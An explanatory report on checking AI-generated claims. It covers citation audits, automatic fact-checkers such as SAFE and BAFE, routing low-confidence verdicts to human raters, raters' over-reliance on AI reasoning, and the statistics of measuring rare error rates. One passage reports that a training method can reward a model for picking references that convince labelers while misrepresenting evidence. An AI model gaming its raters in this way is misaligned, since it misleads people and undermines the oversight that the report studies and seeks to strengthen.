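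When a lawyer files a fictitious citation without checking it, the opposing lawyers and the court have to search for a decision that does not exist. A judge can make the lawyer pay for some of that work. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts over inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered him to pay opposing counsel up to $10,000 in legal costs. A single order does not show how often opponents recover what they spend.

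Lookup tools do not help with the subtler mistakes. An AI-written brief can cite a real case for a point the case does not make, and catching this takes a careful reading of the case. The brief can also rely on a decision that a court has since set aside, which takes a citator to catch.

### What citations leave unchecked

A checker who works through a report's citations misses the sentences that have none. Some of these need no source, such as a sentence that introduces the next topic, but others contain claims that the system failed to support. A spot check therefore works better if it samples from all the claims in the report rather than from its list of citations.

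Conclusions drawn from several sources are also hard to check this way. Suppose one paper shows that a drug lowers blood pressure and another shows that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. A report could cite both correctly and conclude that the drug prevents strokes, even though neither paper tested that conclusion. The checker then has to judge the inference. When scientists rated statements from the research system Kosmos, it did worst on this kind of inference.

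A quotation can rarely support a claim that something never happened. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no American president was ever an AI researcher.

Selective citation is harder to notice, because every source a checker opens may support the claim. If nine studies of a treatment found no benefit and a tenth did, a report can cite the tenth accurately and still mislead. Nakano and colleagues warned that their own training method rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both suggest having AI systems look for evidence against a claim as well as for it. Without such help, a person has to search for the missing studies, which the citation was supposed to make unnecessary.

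Researchers have begun to rate the sources themselves. *SourceBench* (2026) scored 3,996 web sources from 12 systems on qualities such as freshness and authority. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits answers into small units and records whether each rests on a credible source. These ratings can help a checker start with the weakest sources, but they can't show that a source is right. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, yet a copy of the decision on the Court's website would still rate highly for authority. Its age would be little evidence against it, since courts still follow many older decisions.

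### How much time a citation saves

Menick and colleagues argue that raters can judge a short quotation faster than a link to a whole page. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that deep research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, so that the effort of verification stays low enough to scale. To measure how much time citations save, researchers would have to time people checking the same claims with and without them. WebGPT's labelers took about ten minutes to compare two answers, but they always had references, so the project does not provide that comparison.

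The times that raters needed in other projects allow a rough estimate. Suppose a checker first reads the cited source and searches by hand only if it does not settle the claim. The average time per claim is then

time = a + (1 − q) × b

where a is the time to check the citation, q the share of citations that support their claims and b the time for a search by hand. Raters who received a short reference text needed about half a minute per claim, and raters who looked through several web pages needed about three. Searching the open web by hand took about 12 minutes. The table uses the lower figure for a quotation and the higher one for a link.

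| Share of citations that support the claim | With an exact quotation | With a link to a page | With no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (GPT-5.4 in the audit by Onweller and colleagues) | 6.7 minutes | 9.2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 71% (OpenAI's system in the audit by Fan and colleagues) | 4.0 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 12 minutes |

On these figures, citations cut checking time by between a quarter and two-thirds. Replacing links with quotations saves about as much time as raising the share of good citations from 48% to 71%. In all four combinations, failed citations account for more than half of the remaining time, because each one leads to a full search.

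The estimate is rough because the times come from projects that checked different kinds of claims, and the 12 minutes include some work besides searching. It also assumes that the checker accepts a supporting source as correct, which is reasonable for a singer's birthplace. On a disputed medical question, the checker would still have to look for contrary evidence after confirming that the source supports the claim, so the citation could save almost no time.

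## Automatic checkers, and people for the doubtful claims

A citation saves a human checker part of the search, provided the source supports the claim. An automatic checker is an AI system that can do the whole search, read the evidence and give a verdict on the claim. Its verdicts are still wrong often enough to need human checks, but people can save a lot of time by concentrating on the claims where its confidence is lowest.

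### How an automatic checker works

Most automatic checkers follow roughly the same steps as a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives the example of an AI answer about green lakes. The answer names phosphorus and nitrogen and continues, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The checker splits the sentence into atomic claims (here, only one) and replaces "these elements" with their names. It then writes a search query, reads the extracts the search engine returns, and searches again if they do not settle the claim. Finally, it compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict, usually with some reasoning.

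A sentence with several claims needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The checker in *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) labels the whole sentence false if any claim is false, unverifiable if none is false but at least one lacks evidence, and true otherwise. It also looks for primary sources first and dates its evidence, as professional fact-checkers do.

The search matters because a language model that relies on memory tends to approve its own mistakes. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged 81% of its own answers to one set of questions correct when it had no search engine, and 64% when it had one. The answers scored 63% when compared with the known ones.

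Automatic checkers can misjudge a claim even when they are given the right page. Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the page that human raters had used to decide each claim. The models judged 65 to 75% of the claims correctly, compared with 53% for calling every claim supported. All six did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, for example, was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims.

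When the researchers also showed the models the question and the whole answer, the four smaller models called many more claims supported. One went from 54% to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the specified claim. The two commercial models' performance fell comparatively little. With a small model, rewriting each claim to stand alone is therefore safer than supplying the whole answer as context.

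### SAFE against human annotators

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024, and it influenced many later checkers. By default it runs five Google searches for each atomic fact. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, at about a twentieth of the cost. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

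The human verdicts came from the FActScore project, whose annotators compared biographies with Wikipedia alone. Wei and colleagues settled the 100 disagreements themselves with Google Search. Some of the verdicts they counted as annotator errors were therefore correct given the source the annotators used. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. His Wikipedia page does not confirm that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the page about the film does.

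The sample also left out every fact on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, so nobody counted any mistakes they shared. If the 100 cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on 24% of the disputed 28%, or nearly 7% of all the facts, and any shared mistakes would add to that.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE again on 786 facts, this time against the majority verdict of three people with full internet access. They also tested the automatic version of FActScore and their own checker, BAFE.

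| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Computing time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

The FActScore project had paid people about 4 dollars per biography. Compared with that rate, SAFE cost about an eighth as much in this test, and BAFE about a sixtieth. The software runs without human work and can check many answers at once.

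BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if that page does not support the fact. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fewer searches worked better because encyclopedia pages give more context than search extracts, and because SAFE's repeated searches returned many duplicates.

They then used BAFE to check biographies of different lengths by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biographies contain eight to nine times as many errors. The trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because BAFE disagreed with people on 11% of facts in the earlier test, which is more than the share it marked as false at any length.

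Other tests suggest that details of a checker's design matter a lot. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators compared SAFE's lists of claims with a newer method's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 comparisons. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that an AI system with a fact-checking tool matched the reference labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But two versions of GPT-4o without the tool scored 63% and 78%, although they differed only in their instructions and in how software read their replies. A checker's published accuracy therefore applies only to the exact set-up the researchers tested.

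In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), AI judges agreed with one annotator on 80 to 90% of claims. Two human annotators who labelled 49 of those claims agreed with each other on 88%. Once a checker agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, human labels can no longer show clearly whether it is improving.

### Errors in the reference labels

An automatic checker can be marked wrong for a correct answer if the reference label is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 sets of test claims and ran four AI models on them. They picked out 344 examples where a model disagreed with the label and three AI judges found its reasoning sound. Two people then read each one, taking about four minutes. They judged the label wrong in 117 cases and open to dispute in 159, and found that the model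 had made a mistake in the other 68. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the disputed examples, one specialised checker fell from second place to fifth.

At that pace, reading the 344 examples takes two people about 46 person-hours, while reading the whole collection would take 233. But this method cannot find a wrong label that all four models agree with.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also describes people settling conflicts between AI verdicts and older labels. The AI systems scored higher under the corrected labels, but some increase is almost inevitable with this method. When there are only two possible verdicts and people re-examine only the cases where an AI system disagreed with the label, every label they change raises that system's score.

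Eldifrawi and colleagues looked for claims on which three language models all disagreed with the human label in AVeriTeC, a collection of published fact-checks. They concluded that 57 of the 500 test labels rested on outdated or incomplete evidence. One of their examples is the claim that the American Surgeon General had previously said masks did not protect the public from the coronavirus. AVeriTeC labels it true, but all three models called it false because officials later reversed the advice. The label was right, because the Surgeon General did say this in February 2020. Agreement among AI systems is therefore not enough to overturn a human label.

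### Sending people the doubtful claims

Jain and colleagues tested whether people and an automatic checker are more accurate together than either alone. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference label.

The checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that had trained on fact-checks written by people. It checked every sentence 50 times. Software discarded the attempts with a faulty format, which left 33 on average, and the most common verdict became the checker's answer. Its confidence was

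confidence = attempts that gave the most common verdict ÷ all valid attempts

If 20 of 33 attempts ended in "accurate" and 13 in "inaccurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. The checker's accuracy rose roughly in line with its confidence.

The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, to rate the sentences without AI help. Individually, they averaged 75.1% accuracy and 25.2 ratings an hour. The majority verdict of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). The checker alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences.

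Replacing the checker with people would therefore have made the verdicts worse. Instead, the researchers accepted its verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The published figures imply that the checker was right on about 92.4% of the remaining 1,638, so

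combined accuracy = (1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918 = 89.3%

This method, called routing by confidence, helps only if people are more accurate than the AI checker on the claims they receive. Here the doubtful sentences were harder for both, but the checker's accuracy dropped by 27 percentage points and the human majority's by only 9.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences. It does not depend on using exactly 62%, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the checker alone.

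### What raters should see

The researchers then looked for ways to help people judge the doubtful sentences. They collected new ratings from ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the checker's output, and the others saw different parts of it. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Checker was right | Checker was wrong |
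|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |
| One-turn debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Software had confirmed that the quotations came word for word from web pages. Raters still had to decide what the evidence showed, so they could reach the right answer even when the checker had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

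Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict led raters to over-rely on the checker. The reasoning gave them a finished argument, which was useful when the checker was right but misleading when it was wrong. The checker was wrong on 40% of the sentences routed to raters, so they saw many bad arguments. Showing the verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone had no clear harmful effect.

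Raters over-relied on the checker even though the tutorial and the screen both told them it could be mistaken. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them. A larger bonus did help in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because mistakes are easier to see in a maze than in an argument.

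Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had earlier compared evidence with explanations directly. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool a checker. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
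|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | Not given |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people judged 73% of claims correctly with the passages and 74% with the explanation, which took them less than half as long to use. But when ChatGPT was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, people who read its explanation did much worse than those who had only the claim. The explanation group was also slightly less accurate overall than ChatGPT itself, so accepting every ChatGPT verdict would have given a higher average score and saved the minute spent checking.

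Raters who caught a wrong explanation mostly did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. One explanation rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details showing that the claim was true. Current AI models contradict themselves less often, so raters can't rely on contradictions to spot wrong explanations.

People shown both the passages and the explanation took the longest and did not clearly do better than people shown the passages alone. It may matter whether people judge a claim before they see the explanation. In the DeepFact study, specialists gave their own verdicts before seeing an automatic checker's case, and they seldom abandoned a correct verdict.

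### Arguments for both sides

One-turn debate was meant to prevent over-reliance. It gave raters two cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, with no rebuttals. Raters no longer did worse when the checker was wrong, but they did no better when it was right, and their overall accuracy of 64.9% was slightly below that of raters with no help. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the checker to argue both sides, and that the debate was twice as long as the next longest form of help. Many raters may have ignored it.

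Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Showing people explanations for and against a claim, instead of the ordinary explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins. ChatGPT ranked him third when arguing for the claim and fifth, correctly, when arguing against it, but readers couldn't tell from the two texts which rank was right.

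In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this with harder questions. They gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and let them question a chatbot. Each person answered four questions, and the chatbot was right on three of them. People averaged seven minutes per question and reached 71% accuracy, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot. Those who first read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but were not clearly more accurate overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

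Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Routing by confidence avoids much of this problem by keeping people away from verdicts they would probably make worse.

Readers outside such experiments may be misled in the same way. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that AI fact-checks could leave people worse at telling true political headlines from false ones. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* reports that wrong AI labels misled crowd workers, who were less confident in the resulting mistakes. Asking raters how sure they are takes a few seconds and could help show which claims need a second opinion.

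### Why the benefit of help disappeared

In a further round of the DeepMind study, 264 people saw search results and quoted evidence. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 71.3% for the original raters, and this raised combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so many of them had already practised.

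Raters became more accurate with practice. When the researchers drew on the same pool for a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the doubtful sentences it was 74.1%, about what less experienced raters had reached with the quoted evidence. The evidence now made no clear difference. Raters who saw the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, scored only 70.0%.

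A likely explanation is that practised raters could find and weigh the evidence themselves, so the quotations gave them little new information, while a persuasive wrong argument could still mislead them. Weaker raters may also have stopped taking part, which would raise the average without anybody improving.

Combined accuracy in that round was 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with quoted evidence. Practice alone could therefore account for about half of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The ten separate groups provide the fairest estimate of what the evidence added for newer raters. In those groups, it raised accuracy on the doubtful sentences by six points, or about 17 sentences out of 280, which adds 0.9 points to accuracy on the full set.

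An organisation that uses the same raters for months should therefore keep a few of them working without AI help. If the raters with AI help no longer do better than those without it, the help is wasting their time or making them less accurate.

### How much human work routing saves

Routing cut the number of sentences people had to judge by 85%, from 1,918 to 280. It cut the hours by a smaller share because each rating took longer. In the round with quoted evidence, raters made 14.8 ratings an hour, or about four minutes each, compared with 2.4 minutes in the first round. The hours below are calculated from those two rates.

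| Method | Human ratings | Person-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 0 | 0 | 87.7% |
| One person per sentence | 1,918 | 76 | 75.1% |
| Majority of about 5.5 people per sentence | 10,549 | 419 | 80.6% |
| Checker, with one assisted person per doubtful sentence | 280 | 19 | About 90% (calculated) |
| Checker, with about 5.5 assisted people per doubtful sentence | 1,540 | 104 | 91.3% |

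Routing saves about three-quarters of the hours, whether one person judges each sentence or several do. The extra time per rating comes partly from harder sentences and partly from AI help, which slowed raters down in every form. Experienced raters were also slower in general. In the last round they averaged 13.0 ratings an hour on the full set, though most worked with AI help. At that pace, rating every sentence once would take 148 hours, and routing would save nearly 90% of them.

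In the table, the checker alone made 236 mistakes. Having one assisted person check each doubtful sentence reduces that number by about 41 and takes 28 minutes per mistake removed. Adding four or five more people per sentence removes about 28 more, but takes three hours per mistake. Someone with a fixed number of hours would therefore usually correct more errors by having one person check the doubtful claims in several batches of output than by having five people check one batch.

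These figures apply to a checker built on a 2024 model. A current checker would probably be more accurate, which would leave fewer errors for people to find and may reduce their advantage on the doubtful claims. Before adopting routing, a team should confirm that its raters are still more accurate than its checker on those claims.

### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence misses mistakes in the checker's high-confidence verdicts. In the DeepMind study, about 111 of the checker's 236 mistakes were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The researchers accepted the other 125 without a human check. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

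The checker's confidence measures how consistently it reaches the same verdict. If a prominent web page has the wrong date, the checker may find that page in all 50 attempts and reach the same wrong verdict. The three models that misjudged the claim about the Surgeon General would also have looked confident by this measure.

Sending people more sentences does not solve the problem either. Based on the published figures, the unassisted human majority was wrong on about 18% of the confident sentences, and the checker on fewer than 8%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 23% of these sentences, and the checker would be right in about seven out of ten of those cases. A disagreement is therefore worth sending to a more careful rater, but it is weak grounds for overturning the checker's verdict.

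People can catch a checker's mistakes only if they don't make the same ones, and there is little evidence on how often people and checkers make the same mistakes. On the doubtful sentences, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time when the checker was right and 61.5% when it was wrong, so their mistakes overlapped somewhat. In the first DeepFact audit, the specialists and the automatic checker both misjudged 16 of the 143 hidden test claims, compared with about 15 expected by chance if their mistakes were unrelated.

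That is encouraging, but the DeepFact researchers wrote most of those errors themselves. AI systems' own mistakes may come from misleading sources that also fool people. The DeepMind study used its trained raters' verdicts as the reference labels, so it could not detect a mistake that the raters shared with the checker.

Some of the hours that routing saves should therefore go to checking a random sample of confident verdicts. In a system like DeepMind's, a sample of 100 would contain about eight mistakes on average. Careful raters should check the sampled claims without seeing the checker's verdicts or the evidence it selected, because that evidence may leave out the page that proves a verdict wrong. Any mistake they find also shows what to look for in other confident verdicts, such as a source that the checker relies on too heavily.

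## How many claims people can check: samples, hours and error rates

People have less work when they check only the claims that an automatic checker is unsure about, but an organisation still has to decide how many claims they should check and what it can learn from the results. Both depend on how long each check takes, how rare errors are and how often the people checking are wrong.

### Minutes per claim

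| Checker | Minutes per claim | Claims in eight hours | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with a short reference text | Under 0.5 | About 1,000 | None published |
| Rater recruited online, judging a sentence | 2.4 | 200 | 75% |
| Rater with web pages that software has found | 3 | 160 | None published |
| The same rater, judging one claim from each answer | About 5 | 96 | None published |
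| Reader with a search engine | Under 6 per news article | Over 80 | Recognised 59% of misleading articles |
| Annotator searching by hand | 12 | 40 | None published |
| Specialist, unaided | 17 | 28 | 61% on hidden test claims |
| Specialist, including three audits | 25 | 19 | 91% on hidden test claims |
| Professional fact-checker | A fraction of an hour to 3 hours | 3 or more | None published |

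The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the checkers. The specialists, for instance, had much harder claims than the online raters. Assuming eight hours of steady work is optimistic, because in Huang and colleagues' pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse as a session went on.

### Checking everything

For a service that gives a million answers a day, with 11.3 claims in each, one rater's verdict on every claim would take

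1,000,000 × 11.3 × 3 minutes ÷ 60 = 565,000 person-hours a day

That would take about 70,000 people working seven days a week. If they had to search for evidence by hand, they would need 2.3 million hours, and unaided specialists would need 3.2 million.

A team of 100 raters could check 16,000 claims a day, or about one in 700 of those the service makes. If 1% of the claims were false, the service would make 113,000 false claims a day. The team would see about 160 of them, but could still measure how common false claims are.

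### Measuring an error rate

Suppose raters check a random sample of claims and never make mistakes. The number of claims they need is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the true error rate and e the margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that about 95 samples in 100 would give an estimate within the margin. Before the check nobody knows p, but the formula gives its largest answer when p is 50%. With a margin of five percentage points, that answer is 385 claims, which take one rater about 19 hours at three minutes each.

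The formula does not include the total number of claims the system has produced. The total matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of it, and then fewer claims need checking. A batch of 10,000 claims requires a sample of 371, while a batch of ten million requires 385.

A margin of error of five percentage points is of little use for a system that is wrong 2% of the time. The next table shows how much checking smaller margins require.

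| True error rate | Margin | Claims | Hours at 3 minutes | Hours at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 385 | 19 | 32 |
| 13% | 2 points | 1,087 | 54 | 91 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 3,012 | 151 | 251 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 points | 7,622 | 381 | 635 |

In the last two rows, the margin is a quarter of the error rate, so people must check roughly 61 ÷ p claims, where p is the error rate. Each time developers halve a system's error rate, people must check about twice as many claims to measure it with the same relative precision.

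The formula also works badly when a sample contains only a few errors. If raters find three errors in 385 claims, the formula gives a range from just below zero to 1.7%, and an error rate can't be below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3% to 2.3%.

A random sample also represents only the answers it could have included. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a sample of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI used to forecast how often a new model would break its content rules. The sample came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out conversations with images or other media. If those users ask different kinds of questions from other users, a larger sample of their conversations will not correct for the difference.

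### Several claims from one answer

The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent, which is rarely true within a single answer. If an AI system wrongly states that ambulances in Japan charge a fee, it may then give a false price and false advice about insurance. A rater who checks all three claims has found only one underlying mistake.

To allow for this, multiply the sample size by

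1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of claims checked in each answer and ρ the correlation between verdicts on claims from the same answer. If ρ is 0, the claims are unrelated and no correction is necessary. If it is 1, each answer is either all true or all false, and checking a second claim is a waste of time.

Checking one claim per answer avoids the problem, but then the rater has to read a new answer for every claim. The best number of claims to check per answer is usually somewhere in between. The table assumes a ρ of 0.1, two minutes to read an answer and another 2.8 minutes to check each claim.

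| Claims checked per answer | Answers | Claims | Hours for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 31 |
| 3 | 154 | 462 | 27 |
| All 11.3 | 69 | 782 | 39 |

The figure of 19 hours is therefore a minimum.

A team can estimate ρ from its first few hundred verdicts, or skip the formula and calculate the margin by resampling. A program draws whole answers at random from the sample, with repeats, and calculates the error rate. It does this thousands of times and measures how much the results vary. When Niwa and colleagues compared automatic checkers, they drew whole questions rather than single answers, because their collection had two answers to each question and both could contain the same mistake.

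### Errors too rare to find

Some errors, such as a fatal drug dose, matter even if they are very rare. A sample may well contain none of them, but finding none still sets an upper limit on how common they are.

If a fraction p of all claims contain such an error, the chance that n independent claims contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

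(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If raters find no errors in a sample of 385 claims, the error rate is below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. To show that it is below one in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 claims and find no errors, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. At the $2.50 per verdict that Niwa and colleagues paid, this would cost $750,000. Even then, the service with a million answers a day could still be making up to 113 such errors a day.

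A safe system can also fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 200,000, half the limit, there is a 22% chance that the sample will contain no errors. After a single error, the upper limit rises from 3 ÷ n to 4.7 ÷ n, and the team needs about 474,000 claims to reach the same assurance. To pass nine times out of ten, a system needs a true error rate of about one in 2.8 million.

Developers who measure rates this low use software to label the sample. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. These are policy violations rather than factual errors, so people can check for them without searching for evidence. Even at one minute per reply, though, people would need about 12,000 hours to measure that rate to within a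 quarter of its value. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real conversations. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

### When the checkers are wrong

Suppose that raters are right 75% of the time, on true and false claims alike. This is an assumption, but it is close to the 75.1% that online raters averaged in the study by Jain and colleagues, who counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake. If 2% of claims are false, the raters reject three-quarters of those and a quarter of the true ones:

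0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 98% = 26%

If the share of false claims doubles from 2% to 4%, the share that raters reject rises by only one point, from 26% to 27%.

A team can correct for this if it knows how its raters behave. Let s be the share of false claims they reject and f the share of true claims they reject. Then

true error rate = (share rejected − f) ÷ (s − f)

With 26% rejected, this gives (0.26 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 2%, as it should.

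The correction often fails when errors are rare. Here it doubles any sampling error, because it divides by 0.5. To measure a 2% error rate to within half a point, these raters would have to judge about 118,000 claims, compared with 3,012 for perfect raters. The team also has to know f precisely. If the team believed f was 25% but it was really 24%, and raters rejected 26% of claims, the true error rate would be 3.9%, not the 2% the team calculated. Measuring f to within one point takes about 7,200 hidden test claims that are true. If the sample happens to contain few rejections, the formula can give a negative error rate.

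More careful checkers reduce the problem but don't remove it. About a month after the DeepFact audits, Huang and colleagues asked the specialists to recheck ordinary claims and showed them the automatic checkers' verdicts and reasoning. The specialists kept 92.7% of their own verdicts. The roughly 7% they changed is several times the error rate that a good AI system may have.

It is much cheaper to have somebody carefully recheck every claim that the first rater rejects. Out of 1,000 claims with a true error rate of 2%, the raters above reject 260, of which 15 are false. If the second check is always right, it clears the other 245, and the team then divides by s to allow for the errors that the first raters missed:

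15 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 0.75 = 2%

A margin of half a point now requires about 4,000 claims. At three minutes for each first check and 12 for each second check, checking takes about 410 hours, compared with 5,900 for the correction alone. The second checkers should search for their own evidence.

### When rare errors make people careless

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* by having people sort images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others.

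In data from an earlier experiment, students knew beforehand what share of the images showed blasts. When one in ten images did, they missed 51.1% of the blasts. They missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms when half the images showed blasts. A majority vote of seven students usually did better than one student, but when one in ten images showed blasts, the vote missed more of them than a single student did, because the average student missed more than half.

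The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed blasts. A third of the images people saw were test images, on which they got immediate feedback. When a fifth of the test images showed blasts, people missed 35 to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the other cells. When half the test images showed blasts, people missed fewer blasts but wrongly flagged more of the other cells.

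Asking for a probability instead of yes or no also helped. With the rarer test blasts, the combined answers of nine people missed 28% of blasts when they answered yes or no, and clearly fewer when they gave probabilities. Epping and colleagues then used the test images to adjust the probabilities, p, with the formula

ln(new odds) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

where α and β are numbers that make the estimates fit the known answers as well as possible. If both were 1, for example, an estimate of 40% would become 64%. Adjusting each person's estimates alone made individuals miss more, about 60%. But when the researchers also adjusted the group's average, the group missed only about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other cells.

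These percentages don't apply to fact-checking, because judging a claim usually takes a search and judging a cell takes only one look. But the same thing could easily happen to a rater who has approved fifty true claims in a row and stopped reading the pages closely. A team can guard against it by making about half the hidden test claims false and telling raters at once when they get one wrong.

That may also make raters reject more true claims. Suppose it raises the share of false claims they catch from 50% to 75%, and the share of true claims they reject from 5% to 10%. With an error rate of 2%, they would catch five more errors in every 1,000 claims but create 49 more false alarms, which take about ten hours to recheck. Either approach works for measuring the error rate, as long as the team estimates both shares under the raters' normal working conditions.

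Test claims also go out of date. Of the 85 questions that Niwa and colleagues used, 21 have answers that could change within a year, so somebody has to keep checking the known verdicts.

### How often current models are wrong

The right sample size depends on the error rate, but developers publish few figures for the share of claims that are wrong in general answers. Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, based on thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access judged the answers.

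| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If each answer had 11.3 claims and 0.8% of claims were false, a service giving a million answers a day would make about 90,000 false claims a day. A sample of 385 claims would contain about three. If the errors fell at random, 8.7% of GPT-5.2's answers would contain at least one. The reported figure is lower, at 5.8%, possibly because errors cluster in certain answers, the answers were shorter, or some errors were minor.

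If the grader wrongly rejected just 0.5% of true claims, more than half of GPT-5.2's apparent errors would be false alarms. Newer versions don't always do better, as the error rate of OpenAI's models went from 1.1% to 1.5% and then to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of confirming the drop from 1.5% to 0.8%, people would have to check about 3,640 claims from each version, which would take about 600 hours in total at five minutes per claim.

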